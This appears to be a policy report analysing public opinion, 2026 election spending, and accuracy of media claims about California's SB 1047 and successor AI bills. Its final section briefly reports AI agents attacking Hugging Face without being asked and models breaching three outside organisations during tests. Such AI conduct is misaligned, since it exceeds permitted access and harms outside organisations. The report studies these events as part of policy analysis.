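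Polls could correct such mistakes, and Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* They polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a spending proposal before a 2008 special session and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House members. Those members were more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

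That result depended on legislators reading what they received. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' views on an online dashboard. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no more accurate about those views afterwards. New Mexico's legislators had received local polling on a question they were about to vote on, which may explain why it had an effect. A statewide advocacy poll on SB 1047 is less useful to legislators because it has no figure for their district and they have good reason to suspect its wording.

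### Stories, experts and unread emails

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how to get legislators interested in AI policy at all. They worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators, randomly sending some a story about a person affected by AI, some expert information, and others a more general message. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as an ethical problem or as a matter of economic and technological competition. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by who clicked on links to further material and who signed up for a webinar.

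Stories produced about as much engagement as expert information, and both produced more than the general message. This is useful for campaigners, since people tend to assume that technical subjects call for technical arguments. But a legislator who clicks on a link won't necessarily vote for the bill. The emails also came from a think tank, so the experiment shows what can get a legislator's attention but provides little evidence about the effect of pressure from voters.

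Legislators showed little interest in any case. In December 2021 the same researchers and a colleague emailed 7,355 legislators to invite them to take a survey on AI policy, and 129 legislative offices took part, fewer than 2%. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined those answers with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022 in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They found broad bipartisan support in that period, partly because neither party had an established position and legislators deferred to experts they saw as nonpartisan. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and proposals moved from general principles to stronger regulation.

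The timing of that experiment matters when applying it to later bills. Legislators who know little about a subject and have no party line to follow have to look to others for guidance. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. An email from a think tank could plausibly have had some influence on people in that position. By 2026, though, a legislator considering an AI safety bill would have heard from several companies, two rival campaign networks and probably some constituents.

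### How much weight voters gave AI

Voters gave AI very little weight in 2024. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and very few named AI that year. In the national exit poll of November 2024, Edison Research asked voters which of five issues had mattered most to them: democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration or foreign policy. AI was not an option, and presumably few voters would have chosen it.

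NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters in November 2026 that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote.

The second figure means that 56% of voters called AI a major factor, not that they considered it the top issue. The same voters could also call the cost of living, health care and immigration major factors, and might not pick AI if they had to choose one. The 2024 question made people choose, whereas the 2026 question asked only about AI. Attention to AI clearly grew a great deal between the two polls, but they don't show how far it rose in voters' ranking of issues.

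The 56% is also weak evidence of public opinion on the risks that SB 1047 dealt with, because the question combined AI with data centres. People object to data centres over electricity bills, water and noise, and those objections were behind many of the clearest votes of 2026. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data-centre development. *Make It Make Sense* (Hernández and Cramer, 2026) reported a count showing nearly 84% support for a measure that would in effect ban data centres in Alhambra, near Los Angeles. None of these measures required developers to test their models.

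The May 2026 poll in Jay Obernolte's congressional district gives a better comparison of the issues, because the same people answered questions about three of them. Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely voters there on 14 and 15 May for the Tech Oversight Project, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Respondents gave their own position on each proposal, then said how a candidate's support for it would affect their vote.

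| Proposal | Oppose it | Less likely to vote for a candidate who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 43% |
| Weakening California's chatbot laws, which protect children among others | 58% | 53% |
| Speeding up data-centre permits by bypassing local communities | 60% | 56% |

Voters in the district opposed all three proposals at nearly equal rates, but they seem to have cared least about weaker catastrophic-risk laws, the proposal closest to SB 1047. If everyone who was "less likely" to support the candidate also opposed the proposal, then about 77% of those who opposed weaker catastrophic-risk laws would hold it against a candidate, compared with 91% for chatbots and 93% for data centres.

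All these percentages are probably too high as predictions. The questions may have used the loaded word "weaken", and the group's release gives no figure for voters who would be *more* likely to back such a candidate. Some of the 43% were also presumably Democrats who would never have voted for Obernolte, a Republican, whatever his position on AI. The poll still makes sense as a campaign tool because it shows a specific legislator what his own voters think and that they might punish him, which a statewide poll cannot do.

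Jobs are harder to place in this order because the poll did not ask about them. Officials were worried about jobs early on. When Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials about the coming decades, 48% expected AI to reduce employment in their communities and 17% expected it to increase employment. By 2026, jobs were also a standard part of candidates' speeches about AI. Many voters are therefore worried about AI, but most of them are worried about something other than what an AI safety bill addresses. Legislators might respond by voting for any bill that looks tough on AI companies, which would help an AI safety bill pass. Or they might satisfy the same voters with a bill on chatbots or data centres, without regulating frontier models.

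### The money spent on the 2026 elections

AI companies and their critics put far more money into the 2026 elections than anyone had spent on SB 1047. Most of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry's side, wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Public First, which got part of its money from the AI company Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules.

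Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, NOTUS reported from the group's federal filing. In its next filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported raising another $25.2 million from January to March and having $51.1 million in the bank at the end of March. Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised by then. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which links to the filings, lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

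The totals for the whole campaign are less certain. NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's, by that group's own count, at over $63 million. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political money, listed $37.3 million for Leading the Future's network, but that figure covers only independent expenditures, meaning money spent openly for or against particular candidates. The rest probably went on staff, general advertising and other costs.

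Both networks claimed success afterwards. Leading the Future had backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published the figures, with two races still uncalled. Public First had backed 17, and 10 (59%) won. These win rates mostly reflect the kind of candidate each group chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much backing favourites can inflate a super PAC's success rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to candidates who lost. White found the same general pattern for the AI super PACs, which won races their candidates were favoured to win, while most of the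 money they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and advertising can make more difference. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. In October, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, found that Leading the Future and Public First had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. This is roughly what one would expect from Culpepper's argument once voters start paying attention to an industry.

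### Alex Bores and the 12th district

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan. Newsday (2026) reported before the vote that his AI legislation had angered Leading the Future, which had by then spent more than $7 million on ads against him. The final figure was about $8 million.

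Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Supporters of regulation outspent the industry in that race by more than two to one, so the result is weak evidence that industry money defeated Bores or that other legislators would be deterred from regulating AI. Fortune (2026) put supporters' spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million across several groups. NDTV Profit gives $15 million for Public First, and West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives about $11 million for Public First Action. Each of these figures is more than the industry spent against him. The differences probably come from which committees each outlet included and when it stopped counting.

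Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Voters who wanted a member of Congress in favour of AI safety laws could vote for either man, so the result provides almost no evidence of whether they liked the law. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise warned against reading it as a simple victory for super PAC money. Lasher had other advantages, most obviously that Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the seat, had chosen him as his successor. Some of the ads against Bores attacked his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement, which was unrelated to the RAISE Act.

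In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. That list did not include catastrophic risk, although he had co-sponsored a law about it.

Leading the Future's campaign may also have been meant to affect what other legislators expected. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. For that purpose, whether the ads changed the result matters less than whether a legislator in another state now hesitates to write a bill. Leading the Future spent heavily against Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, while a co-sponsor won the seat. Anyone drawing a lesson from this would conclude that it is risky to write an AI safety bill and fairly safe to vote for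 one.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. Greg Brockman dropped plans to donate a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly, NDTV Profit reported, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

### Scott Wiener and the San Francisco seat

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up after nearly 40 years. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, and in San Francisco both were Democrats. ABC7 News' *Election Results* (2026), updated on 10 July, lists 95,816 primary votes (41%) for Wiener and 69,899 (30%) for Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. In November he led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's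 District 11 race*. Chan conceded the day after the election, although she expected the gap to narrow.

Wiener's win shows that a legislator whose AI safety bill was vetoed could still win a seat in Congress, against a candidate whom Pelosi had endorsed, but it is much weaker evidence that the bill helped him. Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026) presented the contest as a choice between opposing positions on housing. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* described Israel as a central topic. Wiener had also been a prominent legislator for years before SB 1047, and many San Franciscans knew him for his work on housing and transgender rights.

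Some of Wiener's opponents saw him as the technology industry's candidate. 48 Hills, a local news site that favoured Chan, called him a corporate Democrat backed by the technology and real-estate industries in *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026). If Chan's voters agreed, some people who wanted to restrain AI companies voted against Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. He also had help from supporters of regulation, including $3 million that Public First transferred to a committee backing him.

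After his win, Wiener listed housing, health care, clean energy and public transport among his priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). He mentioned AI as one example of what people, rather than corporations, should decide.

### Why the races cannot settle the question

Testing whether voters reward support for AI safety bills would require many races between candidates who differed on that subject but were otherwise alike. In 2026 there were a few well-known races, and the candidates differed on almost everything else as well. The campaign groups also chose where to spend, so the races they spent on were not typical. Races that are already close attract more advertising, which makes it hard to tell what effect the advertising had.

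The national swing towards the Democrats also makes the election results hard to interpret. In South Carolina, two committees in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Critics of the industry pointed to her loss, but Republicans lost in many places that year, and she might have lost whatever the committees spent. The same caution applies to results that supporters of regulation liked. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his work on the state's AI law central to his campaign, but as a Democrat he may also have benefited from the national swing.

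However, politicians draw conclusions without waiting for a well-designed study. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake". If enough of his colleagues believe that voters punished candidates friendly to the AI industry, they will act on that belief even if it is mistaken. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending, though he has an interest in their believing this.

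Some politicians who had taken the industry's help still supported AI regulation, which may be a sign that public opinion influences lawmakers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became Florida's governor-elect, and he supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Neither case proves that voters changed a politician's mind, but both suggest that the donors' money did not determine the politicians' positions.

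Congress may do nothing even when its members fear voters. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side can block federal safety rules with 41 votes, so it can lose many elections and still succeed. It needs to pass a law only if it wants Congress to override the states, and the Senate already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

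Some of the most important state-level decisions came before AI mattered much in elections. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act became law that December. Judging by the polls, public support for AI safety rules stayed about the same throughout, so it cannot explain why one bill failed and the others passed. Public support may have helped keep the issue on the agenda between the veto and the next bill, but the different outcomes must be due mainly to the bills themselves and the people who negotiated them.

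### Popular and absent in Britain

In Britain, public support has not produced even a bill to vote on. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025) surveyed more than 3,500 people for *How Do People Feel About AI?* and found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it. The survey also found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. These questions, like those in many of the American polls, were about a principle.

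The Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, then won the 2024 general election with a large majority. It had the votes to pass those rules, and no British official has a veto like Newsom's. Yet the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

Britain differs from California partly in who can start the legislative process. Any California legislator can introduce a bill and expect a committee to hear it, which is how Wiener brought SB 1047 to a vote without the governor's support. In Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time, and a bill without its backing rarely becomes law. Ministers who no longer want a bill can leave it out of their legislative programme. Members of Parliament then have no vote to defend, and voters who wanted the law have no obvious person to blame.

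## How news coverage and public claims affected the bills

Few voters or legislators read a bill on AI training in full. Most of what they know about one comes from journalists, campaigners and experts. Coverage can make more people aware of a bill. It can also frame the bill by stressing one aspect, such as the cost to companies, over others. And it can relay factual claims about the bill to politicians who have to take a position on it.

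SB 1047 got far more attention than most state bills, mainly between May and September 2024. A bill can become law in California without such attention. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, contrasted the attention the veto got with the many other measures Newsom signed.

People on both sides often framed SB 1047 as a choice between innovation and regulation. Kohler and Klaus thought this misleading, since supporters and opponents generally wanted both innovation and safety and disagreed mostly about how likely and how near the dangers were. Newsom's veto message has traces of the same frame. He opened the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by describing the bill's safeguards against catastrophic harm, then pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's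 50 leading AI companies. But a governor of California would have the technology industry in mind anyway, so the message doesn't show that news coverage influenced him.

Some opponents focused on who was behind the bill. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, had responded to a list of the bill's backers by tweeting "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a movement that includes several large funders of work on the risk of human extinction from AI. A remark like that may lower a reader's opinion of a bill, but it contains no checkable claim about the bill's provisions.

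Factual claims are easier to follow, because anyone can compare them with the bill's text on the day.

### The shutdown duty and open-source models

Opponents often claimed that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would cripple open-source AI. Developers of open-source models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them, but they cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. If a law required them to be able to shut down those copies, they could comply only by not publishing the weights.

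The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* contains an early version of this argument. The alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, says it first objected publicly in May 2024. It acknowledged that the bill did not single out open-source development, and that no openly available model had yet used 10^26 operations in training. But it complained that the bill did not explain how a shutdown would work once other people had downloaded a model.

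That objection was reasonable because the text at the time did not make clear whose copies the developer had to be able to stop. The definition then changed repeatedly.

| Version of the bill | What a full shutdown had to stop | A model that someone else had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | All copies and derivatives on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Arguably within the duty, since the text did not say which person |
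| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Outside the duty if the licence offered everyone the same terms |
| 3 July | The covered model, and derivatives that the developer controlled | Probably outside the duty, but the wording left room for doubt |
| Final text, after the August amendments | Training, and any covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled | Outside the duty |

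The June exception concerned licences that the owner neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, a group that includes most open-source licences. The exception appears in the copy of the bill on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, raised the doubt about the July text. Wiener had written to the firm on 1 July that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August that the bill set this condition for derivatives but not for covered models themselves.

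Ramaswamy had found a real gap, but it was probably much smaller than he suggested. The final text lists unmodified copies of a covered model as the first type of derivative. Ramaswamy's letter cites modified copies as the second item in the July list, so unmodified copies were very likely first on that list too. If so, a downloaded copy was a derivative, and the developer had to be able to stop only the copies it controlled.

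He also argued that every model would need a kill switch, because developers had to install one before training, when they could not yet know whether the finished model would be covered. This is unconvincing, since a company plans and budgets before it spends $100 million on computation. His warning that hackers might exploit a shutdown mechanism was more reasonable.

Four days later, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published the best-known version of the claim. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that the bill required a kill switch in all models above a certain threshold. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on software they had downloaded if they feared it would be deleted, and predicted that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community".

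Ramaswamy had pointed to a missing condition in a definition, but Li mentioned no conditions at all, such as a limit to models that the developer controlled. The July text gave no one a way to delete programs from other people's computers. It did let the attorney general ask a court to order a shutdown or deletion, which may be where Li's wording came from, but such an order would have been against the developer.

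Her article also described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power *or* a training cost of $100 million. A model had to exceed both, as the law firm Orrick (2024) had explained in July. The mistake made little difference at 2024 prices, because 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, but it made the bill look broader.

The day after the article appeared, CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, summarised it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which referred to the bill's restrictions on open-source development. heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* repeated the kill-switch claim to readers in Germany. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI's limits, replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the kill-switch requirement did not apply to open-source models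 once they had left the original developer's control.

### From Li's article to Congress

The day after Li's article appeared, Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that kill switches "would decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system that its developer could turn off at any time.

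Entrepreneurs were already building on closed models, which they reached through the developer's servers and which the developer could cut off at any time. The bill would not have given developers that power over models people had downloaded. Lofgren was more careful than Li in another respect, because she allowed that the risks of open models might justify the precaution. She thought current evidence suggested otherwise, and cited a federal report that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being.

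On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other Democrats in California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto the bill, a step that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called rare. In a passage about open-source software that Roll Call quoted from their letter, the members wrote that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", and that developers could not certify certain outcomes without invading users' privacy. The argument in this passage does not depend on a kill switch.

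The bill required "reasonable assurance" and had never required complete control. Both the June and July texts specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. On the day of the letter, Wiener agreed to replace even that standard with reasonable care.

Fortune (2024) reported the members' agreement with Li and a subsequent statement from Nancy Pelosi calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* adds that both the letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's article, and that Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". By then, Li's reputation may have mattered more than anything specific she had written about shutdowns, because politicians who aren't experts have to trust someone and a famous Stanford professor is an easy choice.

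The claim persisted after the August amendments closed the gap in the bill's wording that had given it some support. FastDemocracy's bill history shows that the July text stayed in place until 19 August, so Ramaswamy, Li and all the members of Congress were writing about a version with the gap. In MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said he had clarified that developers would have to shut down only models in their possession.

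On 6 September, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still listed kill switches among its reasons for a veto. The term was a fair enough description of the final bill, which did contain a shutdown requirement. But the coalition was wrong to say that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", because a developer that had taken reasonable care would have met the bill's standard.

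### How much of this was copying

Much of the reconstruction of these events comes from people who wanted SB 1047 signed. They have often said that Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists supplied an argument that Li repeated and politicians took from her. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, made part of this case during the campaign in *Setting the Record Straight*, telling the members of Congress that their arguments "clearly echo talking points" from industry. Lovely, who wrote against the veto, emphasised that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a startup Li founded.

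There is good evidence that Li influenced Pelosi, who apparently named her, but much weaker evidence that the investors influenced Li. Her article came out four days after Ramaswamy's letter and made a similar argument, but the AI Alliance had been making that argument since May, and Fortune had already listed Li among the bill's critics on 15 July. She could easily have heard the objection from open-source developers or thought of it herself.

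Lofgren's first letter cites neither Li nor Andreessen Horowitz, but it and Ramaswamy's letter both have a footnote citing the same article in The Verge. The article is about Meta's decision to withhold an AI model from Europe, and both letters cite it as evidence that companies might withhold models from California. Perhaps Lofgren and Ramaswamy had seen the same lobbying material, but the news about Meta was recent and widely known, so two opponents of the bill could have found it separately.

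The criticism, whoever started it, led to amendments in June and August that narrowed the shutdown duty in response to open-source developers. Each amendment made the criticism less true. Its effect on the votes is harder to judge. Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo also wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly, in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, but the Assembly passed the bill. In the Senate, votes against SB 1047 rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the bill had become weaker. Coverage and private lobbying may each have contributed to that increase, but we cannot separate their effects using the vote totals.

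Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by size and cost, which is a separate objection from the one about shutdowns. Li's article may still have made the veto easier for him by showing that respected people opposed the bill, but nobody has shown that he believed the kill-switch claim.

### The better objection about open-source models

Opponents' argument about testing before release was stronger than their argument about the kill switch. A developer would have had to test whether other people could make its model dangerous by modifying it, including by removing safeguards, and to withhold the model if the risk was still unreasonable. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Neither is possible once a model's weights are public, so the developer of an open model has to be confident in advance about nearly everything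 that strangers might do with them.

Mark Lemley, a law professor, made roughly this point in an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He said that companies that release their code cannot track what others do to it or make sure that an off switch works, and that the amendments had reduced the burden but not removed it. SB 1047 could therefore plausibly have discouraged a company like Meta from publishing the weights of its largest future models. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous those models turn out to be, and a supporter of the bill could reasonably say that it was meant to hold back dangerous models.

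The amendments gave open-source developers some relief. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the restriction to models "controlled by the developer". But the fine-tuning rules were badly drafted. Read literally, the final text reproduced by LegiPlex counts a lightly fine-tuned model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Cheap modifications, the usual way to strip out safeguards, seem to fall outside the definition. The original developer would still have had to consider such modifications in its tests, but a court might have struggled to work out who was responsible afterwards.

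Lofgren also made a serious complaint about testing. She noted that developers had no standard evaluations to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. Supporters replied that leading companies had already promised the White House to test for such dangers. That shows the companies thought some testing was possible, but a voluntary promise to try is easier to keep than a legal duty whose breach can cost $10 million.

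Andreessen Horowitz's arguments about startups were weaker. Ramaswamy cited startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors as evidence that early-stage companies would exceed the $100 million threshold, but that threshold applied to the cost of one training run. He also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. His three examples had used their computation in initial training, for which the threshold was 10^26.

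### Whether developers could have gone to jail

Another common warning, that AI developers could go to jail, had some basis in the bill's text until the August amendments. The June version required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the legislature's lawyers noted in their summary that the bill expanded the crime of perjury. According to Ramaswamy's letter, the July version required the signer to describe the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail.

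In California, perjury means swearing to something one knows is false. An executive could therefore have gone to prison for lying to the state about a covered model. Making an honest mistake about the model's risks would not have been a crime, nor would building a model that later caused a disaster.

Ramaswamy conceded that perjury required "willfulness", but argued that the subject was so uncertain that executives would fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely catastrophe. He expected their lawyers to tell them to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. That seems quite likely. His other complaint, that startups had no exemption, mattered less, because only startups with a covered model would have had to certify anything.

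People who warned of jail in July were exaggerating a real provision. The provision had been removed by the final votes, and the lawyers' summary of the final bill refers only to a statement of compliance.

Kohler and Klaus think the penalty was arguably unnecessary and helped draw criticism to the bill. It gave opponents a claim that was alarming, easy to remember and partly true.

### Supporters' claims

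Supporters exaggerated too. Gandhi's reply to the members of Congress was right about the shutdown duty, at least under the text of 19 August. But he called it "just outright false" that developers would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards. The June text had required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's. The legislature later softened this to a duty to consider the guidance. Lofgren's claim was out of date and overstated the July text, but it had a basis in the June text.

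Gandhi also wrote that responsibility for an open-source model would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it. Under the final text, that person would also have had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $30 million at the prices the bill assumed. He said the bill created a public computing cluster, but the version that passed would only have set up a group to plan one, if the legislature later provided money. He cited 77% support among likely voters without mentioning that the pollster had given them a one-sided description of the bill.

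On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and correctly said that it had no licensing system. Wiener cut the bill substantially eight days later, and Bengio and Hinton still supported it, so either the earlier version had been more than the minimum or they preferred an inadequate law to none.

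A supporter writing in The Nation (2024) dismissed as "malarkey" the idea that the bill would stifle innovation and end open-source AI. The bill certainly would not have ended open-source AI, but the writer did not address the worry about the largest open models, and readers would not have learned that it needed an answer.

The opponents' errors were probably more serious, because the kill-switch and jail claims concerned what the law would do to ordinary programmers and founders. Most of the supporters' errors were about details or how strong the case was. But this comparison covers only a handful of prominent documents. To find out which side misled more people, a researcher would have to collect a representative sample of articles and posts, check each claim against the bill's text at the time, and estimate how many people saw it.

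### What framing experiments can show

Even accurate coverage has to stress some things over others, and experiments can test whether the choice of emphasis changes opinions. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages about the same subject, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers must come from the messages or from luck.

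*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, then answered questions about AI and about policies to prevent harm from it. A comparison group went straight to the questions. The researchers converted answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

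This design can show whether a message is more persuasive than no message. It is less good at showing that a particular frame matters, because reading any short text about AI may change people's answers. Participants also answered right after reading and did not hear from opponents, whereas in a campaign people hear from both sides and decide weeks later.

In a smaller pilot survey, the institute asked 250 people what they thought AI was, showed each of them one of five short definitions, and asked again. Afterwards, 21% reported that their understanding had changed. The most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as something conscious. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so some of the shift may have come from answering the same questions twice.

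All the messages in the three main experiments were about bias in AI systems, in areas such as policing and health care. None dealt with frontier models or catastrophic risks, and two of the three experiments took place before most Americans had much experience with chatbots. The results are therefore poor evidence of how coverage affected views of SB 1047. The September 2024 poll by AIPI and Dean Ball is better evidence. The longer set of arguments in that poll reduced support for the bill by eight points, but supporters remained well ahead.

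Experiments on the public also don't show how framing affects governors or legislators, who read the news but hear from lobbyists, staff and colleagues too. Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators come closer to showing this, but no vote was at stake.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2024, Lofgren objected that SB 1047 dealt with "hypothetical existential risks". By 2026, AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The order of events in California rules out some explanations for the state's response.

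| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Legislators introduce SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack |
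| 31 August | Last day for the legislature to pass most bills |
| 5–11 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a public warning that AI could kill everyone |
| 9 September | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to develop AI safety rules |

The incidents could not have prompted SB 813 and AB 1405, since both bills were more than a year old by then. They could have affected the last amendments and votes, because the July disclosures came while the legislature was still at work. The detailed reports came only five days before 31 August, after which California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills in an even-numbered year. That was too late to do much more than make legislators surer of how they already planned to vote. Coxon resigned after the deadline, so his resignation cannot have influenced the votes.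 It might have influenced Newsom's decision to sign, but it happened in the same week, and he had other reasons to sign.

An effect is most plausible for the order of 18 September. In a POLITICO interview republished by California Political Review, apparently from two days earlier, Newsom said, "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this". He was considering a special legislative session, executive action, and the use of state agencies' existing powers. He also said that the Trump administration's tendency "to do absolutely nothing" spurred him to act. His account is not decisive, because he was a likely presidential candidate and had good reason to present himself as quick to respond. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years before.

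The effect of news coverage is difficult to separate from that of the incidents themselves. The Anthropic breaches provide a little evidence, because they began in April but the company did not disclose them until 30 July. In the months between, politicians had no public incident to respond to. Publicity was therefore necessary for a political reaction. Companies, rather than journalists, first made these incidents public, but journalists brought them to a much larger audience.

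Newsom told POLITICO that he had been talking to legislative leaders, safety advocates and representatives of the AI companies, any of whom could have briefed him on the Hugging Face attack even without news coverage. The coverage probably added pressure, since a governor finds it harder to do nothing about an event that voters have heard of.

In the summer of 2024, newspapers carried many warnings about dangerous AI, some from the most famous researchers in the field, but Newsom still vetoed SB 1047. By September 2026, an AI system had attacked an outside company without being asked to. The reported harm fell far short of SB 1047's definition of a critical harm, but the attack was close to what the bill called a safety incident, and opponents could no longer describe such an attack as hypothetical.

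## The effect of authors, endorsers and opponents

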